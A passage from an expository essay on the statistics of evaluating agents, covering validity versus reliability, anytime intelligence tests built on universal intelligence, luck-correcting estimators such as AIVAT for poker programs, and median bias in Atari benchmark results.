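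A more basic problem is validity, because a reliable and quick test may still measure the wrong thing. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examines tests of sexism, racism and morality, repeats the textbook rule that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give the example of a supposed test of social intelligence that really measures arithmetic. They add that a test can have poor validity because it covers too little of the ability, as a single maze does, or because it also measures other abilities that it shouldn't. Arithmetic questions and single mazes are quick to run and easy to score, so a tester who looks only at efficiency has good reason to choose them.

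A standard formula in psychometrics shows how validity and reliability combine. Suppose the error-free scores on a test have correlation v with the ability that the tester really cares about. If the random error is unrelated to that ability, the actual scores have correlation

v · √ρ.

The first factor depends on what the exercises measure, and only the second improves when the test gets longer.

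This makes it possible to compare a quick, indirect test with a slow, direct one. Suppose the indirect test has v = 0.9 and gains 6 units of signal-to-noise ratio per hour, while the direct test has v = 1 and gains 1 unit per hour. After one hour, the indirect test's scores have a correlation of 0.83 with the ability, and the direct test's only 0.71. The two correlations are equal after about 3.4 hours, and the direct test's is higher from then on, because the indirect test's can never exceed 0.9. Wainer and Thissen defended multiple-choice questions similarly, arguing that an accurate measurement of something slightly different from the target can be worth more than a poor measurement of the target itself.

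Their argument depends on v being high. If the indirect test had v = 0.6, the direct test would overtake it after about 18 minutes. Reliability and running time don't determine v, so a tester has to estimate it from separate evidence, such as how well the same agents perform on the real work the test is meant to represent.

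## The anytime intelligence test: many short environments or a few long ones

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed a test for people, animals and machines of any speed and ability. It is called an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment, and its score should become more accurate the longer it runs. The agent has to learn how each exercise works during the test, so a capable agent may look incapable if the exercises are too short. But longer exercises mean that fewer fit in the available time, which increases the random error in the score.

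### Environments, interactions and rewards

Each exercise in this test is an environment, a small artificial world that responds to the agent's actions. In each interaction, the agent receives a numerical reward and an observation, then chooses an action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work them out as it goes.

One of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples is a grid of 9 by 9 cells whose opposite edges join up. Two objects, called Good and Evil, move around the grid in repeating patterns. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is, and its reward is

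1/(distance to Good + 1) − 1/(distance to Evil + 1).

In the simplest version, Good always moves left and Evil always moves right. An agent that moves at random gets an average reward of 0. An agent that moves at random until it lands on Good, and then keeps moving left, averages close to 1 in the long run. But with 81 cells, finding Good this way takes dozens of interactions on average, and until then this agent does no better than the random one.

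The test builds on Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of universal intelligence. They defined it as the weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards in all environments that a computer program can produce. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because it covers infinitely many environments with endless interaction in each, and because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

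Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced it with a finite score. The tester samples m environments, lets the agent have n interactions in each, and calculates

score = (1/m) · Σ V(μ, n),

where V(μ, n) is the total reward in environment μ after n interactions. If rewards are always positive, even a random agent's total rises with n. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let rewards range from −1 to 1 and also divide the score by n, which turns it into an average reward per interaction. They require each environment to be balanced, meaning that a random agent averages 0 in the long run.

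Hernández-Orallo and Dowe do not allow an environment to be repeated within a test. If they did, the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the total weight, and repeating them would be pointless. Without repeats, a larger m forces the sample to include more complex environments, where the agent may score lower. The expected score can therefore change with the number of environments, unlike with random draws from an ordinary benchmark. As a result, a short test and a long one may measure somewhat different things.

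### Dividing a fixed number of interactions

Suppose a tester can afford 10,000 interactions and can draw environments of similar complexity. The agent needs 100 interactions to work out each environment. Until then, its rewards average 0. Afterwards they average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between environments. If n is at least 100, the expected score is

0.6 × (1 − 100/n),

so the bias is −60/n. Differences between environments contribute a variance of (0.3 × (1 − 100/n))²/m. Luck within environments adds at most 0.0001 if the individual rewards are independent. The last column of the table combines bias and standard error into a root-mean-square error.

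| Environments (m) | Interactions in each (n) | Expected score | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.48 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.54 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With 100 environments, the score is very precise but wrong, because the agent looks like a random one and would again if the test were repeated. With one environment, the score has almost no bias but depends heavily on which environment the tester drew. The best choice in the table is ten environments with 1,000 interactions each.

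The optimum follows from a short calculation. Let L be the learning time, r the average reward after learning, s its standard deviation between environments and T the total number of interactions. The squared bias is r²L²/n², and the variance is roughly s²n/T. Their sum is smallest at

n = (2r²L²T/s²)^(1/3),

which is about 930 here. The best length therefore grows with the cube root of the available time. A tester with eight times as much time should make each environment twice as long and use four times as many of them, which halves the total error. If there were no bias, four times as much time would be enough to halve it.

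The tester rarely knows L in practice. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest that 1,000 interactions will usually be enough in an environment of complexity 5 but too few in a very complex one. They considered multiplying the reward by a correction factor that depends on complexity and the number of interactions. However, the right factor would differ between environments, and they expected endless arguments about it. Multiplying also could not raise the score of an agent that gets 0 for lack of time, since 0 multiplied by any factor is 0.

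A tester could choose m and n to suit the agent, with a few long, complex environments for a strong agent and many short, simple ones for a weak agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe rejected this because the scores would not be comparable. They wanted a single procedure that adapts to every agent.

### Leaving out wasted interactions

The tester can also improve the trade-off by avoiding environments that reveal nothing about the agent. An environment that always gives the same reward takes as much time as any other, but every agent gets the same score in it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments to be reward-sensitive, which means that at every point the agent must have at least two courses of action, no more than n steps long, that lead to different total rewards.

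This requirement still allows irreversible mistakes. An agent may go through a door and never get back, as long as its actions still affect its rewards on the other side. Draughts fails the requirement because a player can reach positions where every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that draughts would meet it with different scoring, for instance if a loss after 45 moves scored higher than a loss after 25.

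Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, were less worried about useless exercises. They proposed drawing games at random from a language for describing games, and expected many to be trivial or impossible. They thought this would do little harm because all agents fail the impossible games and all minimally intelligent agents learn the trivial ones, so the ranking depends on the remaining games. But if useless games make up 90% of a test and take as long as the others, the tester needs ten times as long to get through the same number of informative games. Schaul and colleagues suggested checking automatically whether games are playable and learnable before using them.

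Slow environments also waste test time. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test, the complexity of an environment is the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time within n interactions. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the response time halves the environment's chance of being selected. The time term makes very slow environments rare and the complexity computable.

If the tester sets a time limit for each environment, the agent's speed also matters. A very fast agent that is barely better than random could collect a large total reward by acting often, so the test has to use the average reward. But then the agent can act at random and stop when its average happens to be positive. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer interactions if the agent stops early. For example, if it stops halfway through the allotted time, the average covers only the first half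 of its interactions, which excludes the lucky ones at the end.

### Adapting complexity and time to the agent

The full anytime test begins with an environment of complexity 1 and gives the agent one microsecond in it. After each environment, the algorithm makes the next time limit 1.5 times as long and multiplies the complexity by

1 + (average reward)/2.

An average reward of 1 raises the complexity by half, an average of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a negative average lowers it. The algorithm never repeats an environment, and if it has used every environment at one level, it moves up to the next. The score at any moment is the mean of the average rewards in all environments so far.

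Tying the change in complexity to the size of the reward prevents a form of cheating. If any failure lowered the level by a full step, an agent could score 1 in an easy environment and −0.01 in the next, then return to the easy level and repeat. It would average about 0.5 without solving anything hard. Under Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's rule, an agent can get back to the easy levels only by taking large negative rewards, which lower its score.

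Because the time limits grow so fast, the test uses few environments. If an agent needs one second per action, the first 35 environments, which take only three seconds in total, end before it can do anything. After an hour, the test has completed 52 environments, of which 17 lasted longer than a second. The 52nd alone took 16 minutes. Extending the test to ten hours would add only six more environments. If results vary equally between environments, the standard error over those longer than a second would then fall by only about 14%.

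The 35 empty environments also count as zeros in the final average. Even if the agent averaged 0.6 in the other 17, its score would be only 0.20 after one hour and 0.24 after ten. The score is far too low as a measure of ability alone. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended speed to count, and they acknowledge that a slow agent's score will be less reliable than a fast one's. They left open how long the test would need to be for a person or an ape.

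A tester who knows roughly how fast the agent is can start with a longer time limit, which removes most of the zeros. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that limits the number of interactions instead of the time. An agent that does well in this version but badly in the timed one is capable but slow.

Schaul and colleagues' version divides the time differently, using a Monte Carlo estimate that becomes more accurate as the tester adds rounds of games. In round i, the agent plays 2^i games, half of them with a short time limit T₀, a quarter with 2T₀, and so on up to a single game with a limit of 2^i · T₀. Round 10 has 1,024 games, including 512 at the shortest limit and one at 1,024T₀, and takes 6,144T₀ if every game uses its full limit. A test that started at T₀ and made each limit 1.5 times as long as the last would complete only 19 games in that time.

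The many short games reduce random error, and the few long ones give slow learners a chance to show what they can do. Different machines can also run the games in parallel, which is not possible in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's adaptive test.

Schaul and colleagues also divide each game into a learning phase, in which rewards do not count, and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch and cannot go back. In the example with 1,000 interactions per environment, this split would remove the bias of −0.06, since the 100 interactions spent on learning would no longer lower the average. It would not help if the game ended after 50 interactions, before the agent had finished learning. Schaul and colleagues accept that a time limit too short for learning biases the test towards other aspects of intelligence.

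### Legg and Veness's test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working test and ran it on several learning algorithms. They generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Each program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation. Long programs automatically come up less often than short ones, so there is no need to calculate each environment's complexity. Legg and Veness report that an earlier test required more than two trillion program runs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

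Unlike Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, they allowed the same program to come up more than once, so the sampling probabilities stay the same throughout the test and the expected score does not depend on the number of samples. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a single interaction. About 90% of programs stayed within this limit, and raising it had no measurable effect on the results.

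Most agents faced 10,000 sampled environments for each score, with up to 100,000 interactions in each. At the longest setting, that is a billion interactions for one agent. MC-AIXI, the most advanced of the algorithms, got fewer samples because it needs much more computation. Legg and Veness used several methods to make sampling on this scale feasible.

Stratified sampling was the most effective way to reduce the variance. The tester divides the environments into groups and samples more heavily from those where results vary most. The best sample size for a group is proportional to its probability times its standard deviation. Suppose one group makes up 80% of environments and has a standard deviation of 1, while the other makes up 20% and has a standard deviation of 8. The products are 0.8 and 1.6, so the smaller group should get two thirds of the sample. For the same number of runs, the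 variance is then 2.4 times lower than with ordinary proportional sampling. The score stays unbiased because the tester weights each group's average by its true probability.

Legg and Veness grouped programs by length and by certain patterns of symbols, and estimated the standard deviations during the test. This made the test about four times as efficient. For one of the algorithms they tested, programs with ten symbols or fewer fell from almost 40% to 20% of the sample, and programs with 20 to 40 symbols made up more of it.

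They also ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two results, the variance of their average is

¼ · (Var Y₁ + Var Y₂ + 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₂)).

A negative covariance lowers this variance. A random agent that is lucky in one version tends to be unlucky in the other, so the two errors largely cancel. An agent that learns the environment can do well in both versions, and for such agents the improvement was typically less than a factor of 1.5. To compare two agents, Legg and Veness gave both the same programs. Running the test on several processor cores made it about ten times as fast in real time.

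None of these methods can correct for episodes that are too short. With 100,000 interactions per environment, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, from the random agent at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter episodes, and MC-AIXI lost its top rank, though the simpler agents stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI builds a complex model of each environment, which takes a long time to learn. Legg and Veness's first attempts to make it score as well in short episodes failed.

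Episodes that are too short can therefore change the ranking as well as the absolute scores, because they penalise slow learners most. A tester who used 10,000 short episodes could have concluded with great confidence that the strongest agent was mediocre. Legg and Veness thought that even 100,000 interactions might not be enough for some of the more complicated agents to reach their highest scores. All the agents needed longer to learn when the environments had more possible actions and observations, so a length that suits one set of environments may be too short for another.

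### The prototype tests with people

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and Q-learning the same exercises from a simplified version of the anytime test. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. People saw the exercises through a graphical interface. A companion paper, *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, by Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), concluded from tests of Q-learning that this general approach to evaluating algorithms is feasible.

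In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) set out two checks for the prototype: an ordinary learning algorithm should get sensible results, and the gap between people and the algorithm should match the real difference in their intelligence. The prototype failed the second check because, as Legg and Veness report, people did no better than Q-learning.

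This result does not show that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness describe the environments as having only 3, 6 or 9 states, with random connections between them and rewards that followed a fixed random path. They suspected that such simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo listed other possible reasons for the result, including the low complexity of the patterns, the absence of other agents and the fact that the prototype did not adapt to the subject. They accepted that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. Adding more environments of the same kind would have reduced the random error in the comparison but would not have made it more valid.

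### Finding the right interface without training the agent

The prototype's designers knew how to present the exercises to people and to Q-learning. With an unfamiliar agent, the tester has to search for suitable settings first. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo define the agent's score as its best result over all possible settings:

U = max over θ of score(θ),

where θ stands for one combination of timing and resolution. If the tester stops searching before finding the best combination, the result is too low. Their examples include a patient with locked-in syndrome whom others assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. More questions through the wrong interface would not have corrected that mistake.

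A hurried search can also make the score too high. If the tester tries 20 equally good settings and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.19 too high on average. The tester can avoid this by using the first results to choose a setting and then calculating the score only from new environments.

A long search can train the agent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that, in theory, the right sequence of inputs can make any universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program) as intelligent as one likes. A test that trains the agent measures a mix of the agent's current ability and its potential, which biases the score upward. This bias can grow with the length of the test, so more testing can make the score less accurate.

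To remedy this, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose resetting the agent before each round, if it is an artificial agent that can be reset. The tester keeps the record of which settings worked, but the agent loses its memory of earlier environments. The reset must happen between environments because learning within an environment is part of the ability the test measures.

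## Poker agents: removing luck from the score without adding bias

Legg and Veness's paired runs with reversed rewards cancelled part of the luck in their test. Poker researchers correct for luck more directly, by estimating how lucky a player was in each hand and subtracting that amount from the result. If they do this properly, the score is unbiased even when the estimates are poor, and a match against professionals needs far fewer hands.

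### Why poker is slow to score

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then reveals five shared cards in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. The pot goes to the last player left if everyone else folds (gives up the hand), and otherwise to the remaining player with the best five-card hand. In the no-limit version, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Players count their winnings in multiples of the big blind, a forced bet at the start of each hand. Professionals consider 5 big blinds per 100 hands a sizable margin, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

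DeepStack, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em, played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that it won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% margin of error of ±22.0. That margin implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds for a single hand, almost 500 times the 0.05 big blinds per hand that professionals consider a sizable win rate. Measuring a win rate to within ±5 big blinds per 100 hands would take about 870,000 hands. DeepStack's opponents had four weeks to play 3,000 hands each, so that would require about 290 such matches.

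Earlier and later contests had the same difficulty. In 2015, the program Claudico lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Neuroscience News' *Inner Workings of Poker Champ AI Revealed* reports that Libratus beat a team of four professionals in January 2017, in a match that took 20 days and 120,000 hands.

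Two programs can replay the same cards with their seats swapped, which cancels much of the luck of the deal. People cannot do this fairly because they remember the cards. Bridge clubs avoid this problem by giving the same deals to several pairs of players, but this changes the format and compares each pair with others in the same seats instead of with its opponents.

### Subtracting a quantity whose average is zero

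Let x be the result of a hand and w a measure of luck whose expected value is zero. The tester replaces x with

x − c·w,

where c is a constant. Since w averages zero, the expected result doesn't change. The variance becomes

Var(x) + c²·Var(w) − 2c·Cov(x, w),

which is smallest at c = Cov(x, w)/Var(w). With r as the correlation between x and w, the variance is then

(1 − r²)·Var(x).

Statisticians call w a control variate. Suppose an agent wins 1 chip per hand on average. Good cards add 8 chips and bad cards subtract 8, with equal probability. Everything else in the hand adds or subtracts 6 chips, also with equal probability.

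| Cards | Rest of the hand | Result (x) | Luck of the cards (w) | Corrected result (x − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Good | Bad | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Bad | Good | −1 | −8 | 7 |
| Bad | Bad | −13 | −8 | −5 |

Both result columns average 1. The variance falls from 100 to 36, which matches the formula, since r is 0.8 and 1 − r² is 0.36. The tester therefore needs 36% as many hands for the same precision.

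If the tester misjudges how much the cards matter, the average corrected score is still 1, but the variance changes. It is 52 with half the right correction (c = 0.5), 100 with twice the right correction, the same as with none, and 292 with three times the right correction. However, a wrong card probability does bias the score. If good cards really came up 60% of the time, w would average 1.6 instead of 0, and the corrected score would average 1.6 chips too low however many hands the agent played. Poker suits the method because the deck fixes the probability of every card.

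### Estimating the luck of the cards

In 2006, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, applied this idea to every chance event in a game. They start from a value function V, which is a guess at how much a player will win from a given position. Each time a card comes up, they add a correction to the player's result:

average of V over all cards that could have come − V after the card that did come.

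If a lucky card raises V, the player's estimated winnings, to 3 chips above the average over all the cards that could have been dealt, the correction is −3. The average weights each card by its true probability, so before the card is dealt, the correction has an expected value of zero whatever V is. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that the variance of the corrected score is lowest when V equals the true expected winnings, and close to the lowest when V is close to them.

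For limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, the value function assumes that both players follow an expert's rule for betting on the strength of their cards. In 10,000 hands between an expert and a program, the correction reduced the standard deviation from 5.5 to 2.0 small bets per hand. It took about 100 hands with the correction to show that the expert was winning, compared with 800 without it.

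The correction took 0.418 seconds of computing per hand, after some longer calculations that the researchers did once and stored. That is negligible compared with the time a professional takes to play a hand, but it can matter when two fast programs play each other. When the same program played against itself, the correction reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of 5.7. By the variance × cost rule, the correction saves time only if a hand takes more than 0.418/4.7, or about 0.09 seconds, to play.

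An expert has to design this value function separately for each game. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) instead fitted one to records of earlier hands, using simple features such as the strength of each player's cards and the size of the pot. In two-player limit poker, this method, called MIVAT, reduced the standard deviation from 5.67 to 2.39, nearly as much as the expert's function did. The gains were smaller in two-player no-limit poker, where it reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of 1.7, and in six-player limit poker, where the factor was 1.5. White and Bowling suggested that players' strategies in no-limit poker may add a lot of variance, which correcting for the cards cannot remove.

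### AIVAT: correcting for the agent's own choices

A good poker player has to be unpredictable, so poker programs choose many of their actions at random. This adds luck to the score, just as the cards do, because a program may happen to bluff at a bad moment. Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, corrects for both kinds of luck. It can treat the agent's choices as chance events, like the deal of the cards, if the tester knows the probability with which the agent takes each action.

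Suppose an agent bets 30% of the time in some position and checks (stays in without betting) 70% of the time. The value function estimates that betting wins 2 chips and checking wins 1, so the weighted average is 1.3. The correction is 1.3 − 2 = −0.7 if the agent bets and 1.3 − 1 = +0.3 if it checks. These corrections average zero, since 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. If the value function were badly wrong, with estimates of 10 and −4, the corrections would be −9.8 and +4.2, which also average zero but would add a lot of unnecessary scatter.

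An opponent cannot see the agent's private cards, so it would have acted the same way if the agent had held different cards and made the same bets. AIVAT therefore also averages the results for every pair of cards the agent might have held, weighting each pair by how likely the agent was to hold it and bet as it did. Suppose there are three equally likely pairs, which would have won 10 chips, lost 10 and won 10. If the agent would have made the same bets with probabilities 1, 1 and 0.5 respectively, the tester counts (10 − 10 + 5)/2.5 = 2 chips, whichever pair the agent actually held.

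Burch and colleagues compared the methods on a million hands of no-limit hold'em that a fairly weak program played against itself:

| Method | What it corrects for | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Factor of hands saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Nothing | 25.96 | 1.0 |
| MIVAT | Cards | 21.29 | 1.5 |
| MIVAT with averaging over private cards | Cards, other hands the agent could have held | 16.07 | 2.6 |
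| AIVAT | All of these and the agent's choices | 8.10 | 10.3 |

The value function in these tests came from a heavily simplified version of the game that did not distinguish most card situations. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, Burch and colleagues could calculate much better values. When a near-perfect player faced itself, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8%, although the tester knew the strategy of only one side. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, the same value function was less accurate and the reduction was 75%. The average was still accurate, at 0.691 chips per hand compared with a true value of 0.694. Correcting for the random opponent's choices as well raised the standard deviation from 1.44 to 1.78, probably because the value function poorly reflected how that opponent would play.

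### DeepStack and Pluribus against professionals

DeepStack estimates the value of each position while it plays, so Burch and colleagues could use those estimates in AIVAT. They report that this cut the standard deviation by 85%. The variance is then 0.15² = 0.0225 of its original size, so the tester needs about 44 times fewer hands (1/0.0225). A simple control variate would need a correlation of 0.989 with the result to do as well, while a tenfold reduction in hands would need a correlation of 0.95.

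The published margins for the whole match imply a somewhat smaller reduction in the number of hands needed. AIVAT put DeepStack's win rate at 48.6 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of ±4.0 instead of ±22.0. Because the number of hands needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, this reduces it by a factor of (22.0/4.0)², or about 30. For the eleven professionals who completed their 3,000 hands, the same calculation gives factors between 21 and 47. Even at a factor of 30, a margin of ±5 would take about 29,000 hands instead of 870,000.

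DeepStack's overall lead was statistically significant even without AIVAT's correction. The correction made the biggest difference to the results against individual opponents. By chips alone, DeepStack was significantly ahead of four of the eleven players and behind three. With AIVAT, it was ahead of all eleven, and significantly so against ten. Dmitry Lesnoy, for instance, had won 8.7 ± 75.3 big blinds per 100 hands from DeepStack, but AIVAT estimated that he was losing 41.1 ± 13.8.

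DeepStack also played 28 matches that each continued until one player had no chips left. It won 14 and lost 14, so the plain estimate of its chance of winning was 0.5 ± 0.2. Burch and colleagues used each player's share of the chips as the value function, so their estimate of 0.59 ± 0.018 drew on every hand as well as the match results. Reaching that precision from wins and losses alone would take roughly a hundred times as many matches.

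Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported in 2019 that Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, had played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. It lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After AIVAT adjusted for luck, the estimate was a win of 4.8 with a standard error of 2.5. Without the adjustment, it would have taken about 124,000 hands to get a standard error that small. The estimated win is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not quite in a two-sided one.

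Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, analysed the same hands without access to Pluribus's strategy. They could therefore correct only for the cards:

| Method | Win rate (big blinds per 100 hands) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −7.0 | 8.8 |
| Cards only, White and Bowling's value function | −9.8 | 8.5 |
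| Cards only, Kim and Sandholm's value function | −2.5 | 9.9 |
| The same, with less weight on uncertain hands | −2.2 | 7.5 |
| AIVAT with Pluribus's strategy | 4.8 | 2.5 |

They trained their value function on only 1,000 hands at a time, and it made the score less precise than a plain average. They then gave less weight to hands for which the function's estimates were uncertain. This reduced the number of hands needed by 43% compared with their unweighted version, and by 27% compared with the plain average. They estimated that the weighting added a bias of only 0.3 big blinds per 100 hands, which can happen if the weights are related to the results.

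### Choosing the value function after seeing the results

The proof that any value function gives an unbiased score assumes that the tester chose the function without looking at the hands it will correct. Kim and Sandholm showed that breaking this assumption can bias the score heavily. They adjusted a value function until the corrected results of the Pluribus hands varied as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because every chip that one player wins comes from another.

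Kim and Sandholm also deliberately fitted two value functions for each player, one that gave overwhelming statistical evidence that the player was winning and another that gave equally strong evidence, from the same hands, that the player was losing. A tester should therefore fix the value function before the match. If only one set of hands exists, the tester can split it into ten parts and correct each part with a function trained on the other nine, as Kim and Sandholm did for their own estimates.

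### What a tester needs, and language-model agents

To use AIVAT, a tester needs a full record of each hand, the probability of every chance event, a value function, and the probability that the agent would take each action with any cards it might have held. The tester does not need to know the opponents' strategies, so the method works when the agent plays against people. Without the agent's strategy, AIVAT reduces to MIVAT.

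Kim and Sandholm's experiments use poker, but White and Bowling had already suggested how to apply the method to other simulated environments, such as robot football. A simulator produces chance events by calling a random number generator, so the tester can compare the estimated value just before and after each call. The same approach would work for a language-model agent in a simulated environment with random events.

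The agent's own randomness is harder to handle, because a language model can produce an enormous number of different outputs at each step. But the tester only needs to draw a few extra outputs from the model at the same step and estimate how likely each output is to lead to success. The tester then takes the average estimate for the extra outputs, subtracts the estimate for the output the agent used, and adds the difference to the score. This adds no bias, because all the outputs come from the same distribution and the difference therefore has an expected value of zero. The extra outputs use tokens, so the method is worthwhile only if it saves more tokens by reducing the number of runs.

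The possible reduction in variance is also smaller than in poker. In Bjarnason and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified, luck within tasks made up roughly a quarter to a half of the variance of a single-run score. Even a perfect correction for that luck would leave the half to three quarters that comes from differences between tasks. In poker, AIVAT also removes luck from differences between deals, because the tester knows how likely each deal is.

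If earlier agents have completed the whole benchmark, a tester can use their results to estimate how much easier or harder a random sample of tasks is than the full benchmark, and adjust the new agent's score to match. If the earlier agents' results have a correlation of 0.7 with the new agent's results across tasks, using them as a control variate in this way cuts the variance from the choice of tasks by about half.

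## Atari games: few games, few training runs and a biased median

A poker tester can subtract luck because the probabilities of the cards are known. In tests on Atari games, much of the luck comes from how a program happens to develop during training, and those probabilities are unknown. Researchers have to average this luck out by training the program repeatedly, and each run can take days of computing for a single game, so they have used very few runs. They usually reported the median score over games, which is biased when there are few runs.

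### Training runs and their price

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets programs play games for the Atari 2600 console. The standard set has 57 games. Most Atari research tests a learning algorithm rather than a finished agent. Researchers train a neural network from scratch for each game, often for 200 million frames, and record its score. Each time they do this is a training run.

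Two training runs of one algorithm on one game can produce agents with very different scores, because the network starts from random values and the agent makes random choices while it learns. *MHWA* (2026), which tests an agent on 14 games, lists three runs per game. The three agents trained on Atlantis scored 3.3 million, 1.1 million and 0.7 million points, while the three trained on TimePilot all scored between 4,500 and 4,900.

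Each of those figures already averages 16 plays by the trained agent. More plays would be easy to add, but they would not average out the differences between training runs, just as repeating one exercise does not average out the differences between exercises.

Training runs are expensive. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) estimated that training Rainbow, a widely used algorithm, once on each of the 57 games takes 13,680 hours on a graphics processor. This would cost about $36,000 at standard cloud prices, and five runs per game would cost about $179,000. For Agent57, a stronger program from 2020, one run per game would cost about $110,000. A public list showed 17 algorithms with results on all 57 games, and 16 of them came from Google or DeepMind.

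Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points).

A score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a human reference player. For years the usual summary was the median of these scores over all games.

### A hundred runs instead of five

In 2021, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which examined how much such summaries depend on chance when there are only a few runs. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that takes less computing because it has 26 games and only about two hours of play per training run. This let them train several recent algorithms 100 times on each game, whereas earlier papers had typically used between 3 and 20 runs. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly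 drew small groups of runs at random from their 100 and calculated the median that a paper with only those runs would have reported.

The medians varied so much that the order of some algorithms became doubtful. For instance, published scores had put OTR ahead of DER (both are versions of Rainbow adapted to short training), but the resampled results suggested that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the median on Atari 100k needs 50 to 100 runs, which is more than the 20 or 30 many researchers assumed would be plenty and more than most laboratories had the resources for. They also found discrepancies in earlier comparisons on other benchmarks, including the full set of Atari games.

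Besides being scattered, medians from few runs were biased, and the size and direction of the bias varied from one algorithm to another. For an algorithm called SPR, the median from 5 runs differed on average from the median from 100 runs by more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival.

### Why few runs bias the median

The expected value of a median depends on how many runs go into it, unlike that of a plain mean. Suppose a benchmark has three games. An algorithm always scores 20 on game A and 80 on game C. On game B it finds a winning strategy and scores 200 in a quarter of its training runs, and scores 0 in the rest, so its expected score there is 50. The median and mean of the three expected scores are both 50.

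With one training run per game, game B gives either 0 or 200. If it gives 0, the middle score of the three is 20. If it gives 200, the middle score is 80. The expected median is therefore

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35,

which is 15 points too low. Two runs per game raise it to 46 and three runs to 49. The mean over games has an expected value of 50 even with one run.

The bias can also be upward. If the algorithm scored 0 on game B in a quarter of runs and about 67 in the others, its expected score on that game would still be 50, but the expected median from one run would be 55. Two algorithms with the same expected score on every game can therefore get medians that differ by 20 points on average, even when both are tested on the same games.

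Adding games doesn't help either. If all 57 games behaved like game B in the first example, an algorithm trained once on each would score 0 on about three quarters of them, so its median would almost certainly be 0. More training runs per game are needed to bring the game averages close enough to 50 for the median to be right.

### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean instead of the median. The tester pools the scores from all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs on each of 57 games, that means dropping 71 scores at each end and averaging the middle 143.

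The interquartile mean is a compromise between robustness (resistance to extreme scores) and efficiency (precision for a given number of runs). The mean uses every score, but one game with extremely high scores can largely determine it. Such a game has little effect on the median, but so do most other scores. An algorithm could drop to 0 on its 28 worst games out of 57 without changing its median. If scores followed a bell curve, matching the mean's precision would take 57% more scores with the median and about 20% more with the interquartile mean. But Atari scores have a long upper tail, which can easily make the mean the least precise of the three.

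However, the interquartile mean does not estimate the expected score. On 57 games like game B, nearly all the successes would fall into the discarded top quarter, so the result would stay close to 0 however many runs the tester made. Researchers who care about rare successes therefore need another measure.

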